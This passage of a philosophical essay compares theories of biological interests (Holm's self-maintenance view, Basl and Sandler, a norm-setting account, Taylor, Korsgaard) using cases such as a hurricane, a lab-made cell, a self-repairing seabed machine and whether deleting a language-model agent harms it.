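The weak point is the step from having an end to having a good. The would-be musician's goals are her own because she has desires, which a pan lacks. Moosavi points out that one thing can have an end while another benefits from it. The purpose of an exercise routine is to make you fitter, but you benefit, not the routine. A car both carries people and makes noise, and we call only the carrying its function because that is what we want from it. A Merino sheep has ends of both kinds, since its long wool serves us but its heart would still have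 a function if there were no people.

### Holm's answer from self-maintenance

Holm agrees with Basl and Sandler that natural selection cannot be what separates organisms from other things. He asks us to imagine Arto, a simple cell that scientists have assembled from non-living chemicals. Like a bacterium, Arto takes in energy, copies itself and repairs its own membrane. But it has no ancestors, so if the membrane tears and Arto begins to die, Varner has to say that nothing has gone wrong for it. Holm thinks this is a mistake. He proposes that something is in an organism's interest if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance.

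This definition is easier to apply, because we can discover what keeps a cell going by watching it, without reconstructing its evolution. It also gives a better result for mice that scientists have bred to carry a cancer-causing gene. The scientists selected the gene because it causes cancer, so a theory based on selection implies that the gene is doing what it should. On Holm's view the gene is bad for the mouse, since it does nothing to maintain the mouse and will probably kill it.

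Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, replies that Arto's parts do have a selection history, because its designers chose them. He accepts that only a thing that came together by pure chance would have no ends. If he threw some gears over his shoulder and they happened to land in the arrangement of a clock, he says, the result would not be for telling the time. This is convincing about clocks, which are for whatever people use them for, but less convincing about a bacterium formed by chance, because it would still starve without food.

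Basl's other objection is that hurricanes maintain themselves too. A hurricane draws up warm, moist air, which releases heat as its vapour condenses, and the heat draws up more air. By Holm's definition, it seems to be in the hurricane's interest to stay over warm water. Holm anticipated this objection and mentions that the definition could also require a system to make several different parts that each help maintain the whole, as a cell does and a flame does not. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, likewise argue that not every circular process determines itself as organisms do. But Holm prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests and add that these may not matter morally.

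The norm-setting account can exclude the hurricane more easily, because a hurricane that drifts over land just weakens and has no other way of living to adopt. The account also differs from Holm's in how it applies to organisms. Suppose that a bacterium with a stripped-down genome never leaves its broth, and that the missing genes would have contributed nothing to its self-maintenance there. Their removal is then no setback on Holm's view, but it is a harm on the norm-setting account, for the same reason that the soldier's injury is a harm even though the hospital looks after him.

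### Can people harm what they build?

A hypothetical machine on the seabed collects metal, makes its own spare parts and repairs itself. When it runs out of one ore, it learns to use another, and it has kept doing this since its builders died. It would pass the tests for norm-setting. We can compare what the theories imply about this machine with what they imply about things that exist.

| | Singer | Basl and Sandler | Holm | Norm-setting account |
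|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak tree | No interests | Interests | Interests | Interests |
| Hurricane | No interests | No interests | Interests | No interests |
| Cast-iron pan | No interests | Interests | No interests | No interests |
| Language-model agent | Interests only if it can feel | Interests | No interests | No interests, or very slight ones |
| Seabed machine | Interests only if it can feel | Interests | Interests | Interests |

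Basl and Sandler agree with Holm that the seabed machine has interests, but disagree with him about what they are. Suppose its builders gave it a fuse that will destroy it after ten years, so that it won't litter the ocean. Because they chose the fuse for that effect, the machine achieves one of its ends when the fuse burns through. Basl and Sandler therefore seem committed to saying that its destruction is in one respect good for the machine. On Holm's view it is simply bad. Holm's answer is better, for the same reason as in the case of the mouse, and the norm-setting account leads to the same answer. It also implies that we could harm the machine without breaking anything, for example by fencing it into an area with only one kind of ore.

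Moosavi did not write about such a machine, but her reasoning seems to apply to one too. She thinks that if the functions of an organism's parts do not depend on anyone else's ends, the organism itself must be what benefits from them. The same would be true of the seabed machine and its repair arm once its builders were gone.

A language-model agent that runs on a company's servers does not maintain itself. Holm's view and the norm-setting account therefore imply that if the company deletes the agent, it does the agent little or no harm. On Basl and Sandler's view, the deletion frustrates the ends the developers gave the agent. Those ends are hard to identify exactly, because training can leave a model with tendencies that nobody chose. Basl and Sandler admit that they know of no well-developed account of how people's intentions give an artefact its ends.

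The case of brief pain matters here because, if such an agent could suffer, making it suffer for hours could do it great harm, even if it did not repair itself and its power to adapt stayed the same. Failing the tests for norm-setting therefore doesn't show that a system cannot be harmed. We would also need to know that it cannot feel, which none of the tests measures.

### Why should anyone else care?

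A claim that something is bad for a being is about that being, and we need a further premise to conclude that other people must take the harm into account. A farmer could agree that draining his pond would be bad for the algae in it and still, without contradicting himself, see no reason to keep the pond. Moosavi says that having interests is at best a necessary condition for a being to matter to others in this way, and Basl and Sandler rely on the same distinction when they grant that pans have a good of their own.

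Basl imagined the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. She seems to do nothing wrong if she destroys them, and Basl used this to argue that the interests of artefacts do not matter. Moosavi agrees that she does nothing wrong, but observes that this may be because the machines have no interests in the first place. The example adapts Richard Routley's 1973 story in which the last man destroys the remaining plants and animals. Many people feel that he does wrong, but they may be thinking of the beauty or rarity of what he destroys, or of what sort of man would do it, so the story doesn't show that the plants have a claim on him.

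Taylor supplied the missing premise. He thought that once we understand an organism as a centre of life with a good of its own, we will see that it deserves respect, and he gave every organism the same inherent worth. A course of antibiotics kills vast numbers of bacteria, each with the same inherent worth as the patient, so Taylor needed special principles to explain why we may defend ourselves and meet our own needs. On the norm-setting account, he would also have to respect cancer cells and, if respect doesn't depend on what a thing is made of, the seabed machine.

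A biocentrist can make the view less demanding by giving simple beings very little weight. Goodpaster distinguished whether a being counts from how much it counts. But a human body contains about 38 trillion bacteria, and even tiny weights add up over such numbers. Varner avoided this problem by ranking the interests of beings with desires above merely biological interests. A bacterium's interests will then rarely change a decision, so it is unclear how much counting them matters in practice.

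Singer's premise is that we must take suffering into account whoever suffers. This is the easiest premise to accept, since few people will deny that agony gives others some reason to help. But if the norm-setting account relies on it, moral importance depends on feeling. The loss of norm-setting power would then matter only in beings that can feel, and we would still have to explain why it matters in someone like the soldier, who is calm. We would also have to find out which beings can feel, which is hard with insects and harder with machines.

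Christine Korsgaard offers an argument from consistency in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She thinks that when we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as worth pursuing simply because it is good for a creature for whom things can be good or bad. We then can't reasonably deny that what is good for other animals is worth pursuing too. She limits the argument to conscious beings, which excludes plants. But if I value my life because I am a living thing that keeps itself going, I seem to have no reason to exclude algae, and if I value it because of what it is like to live it, the argument depends on sentience again. An egoist can also reject the first step by saying that he pursues his own good only because it is his.

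Canguilhem did not need any of these premises because he was writing about medicine. A physician who has taken on a patient already has a reason to care what is bad for him, just as a gardener has a reason to care about her roses. This explains why the algae's good does not matter to the farmer but would matter to a biologist who had promised to keep the pond alive. But only people who have undertaken to look after something have reasons of this kind. Someone who has promised nothing has no such reason to care about a stranger's illness, and once its builders had died, no one would have such a reason to care about the machine on the seabed.
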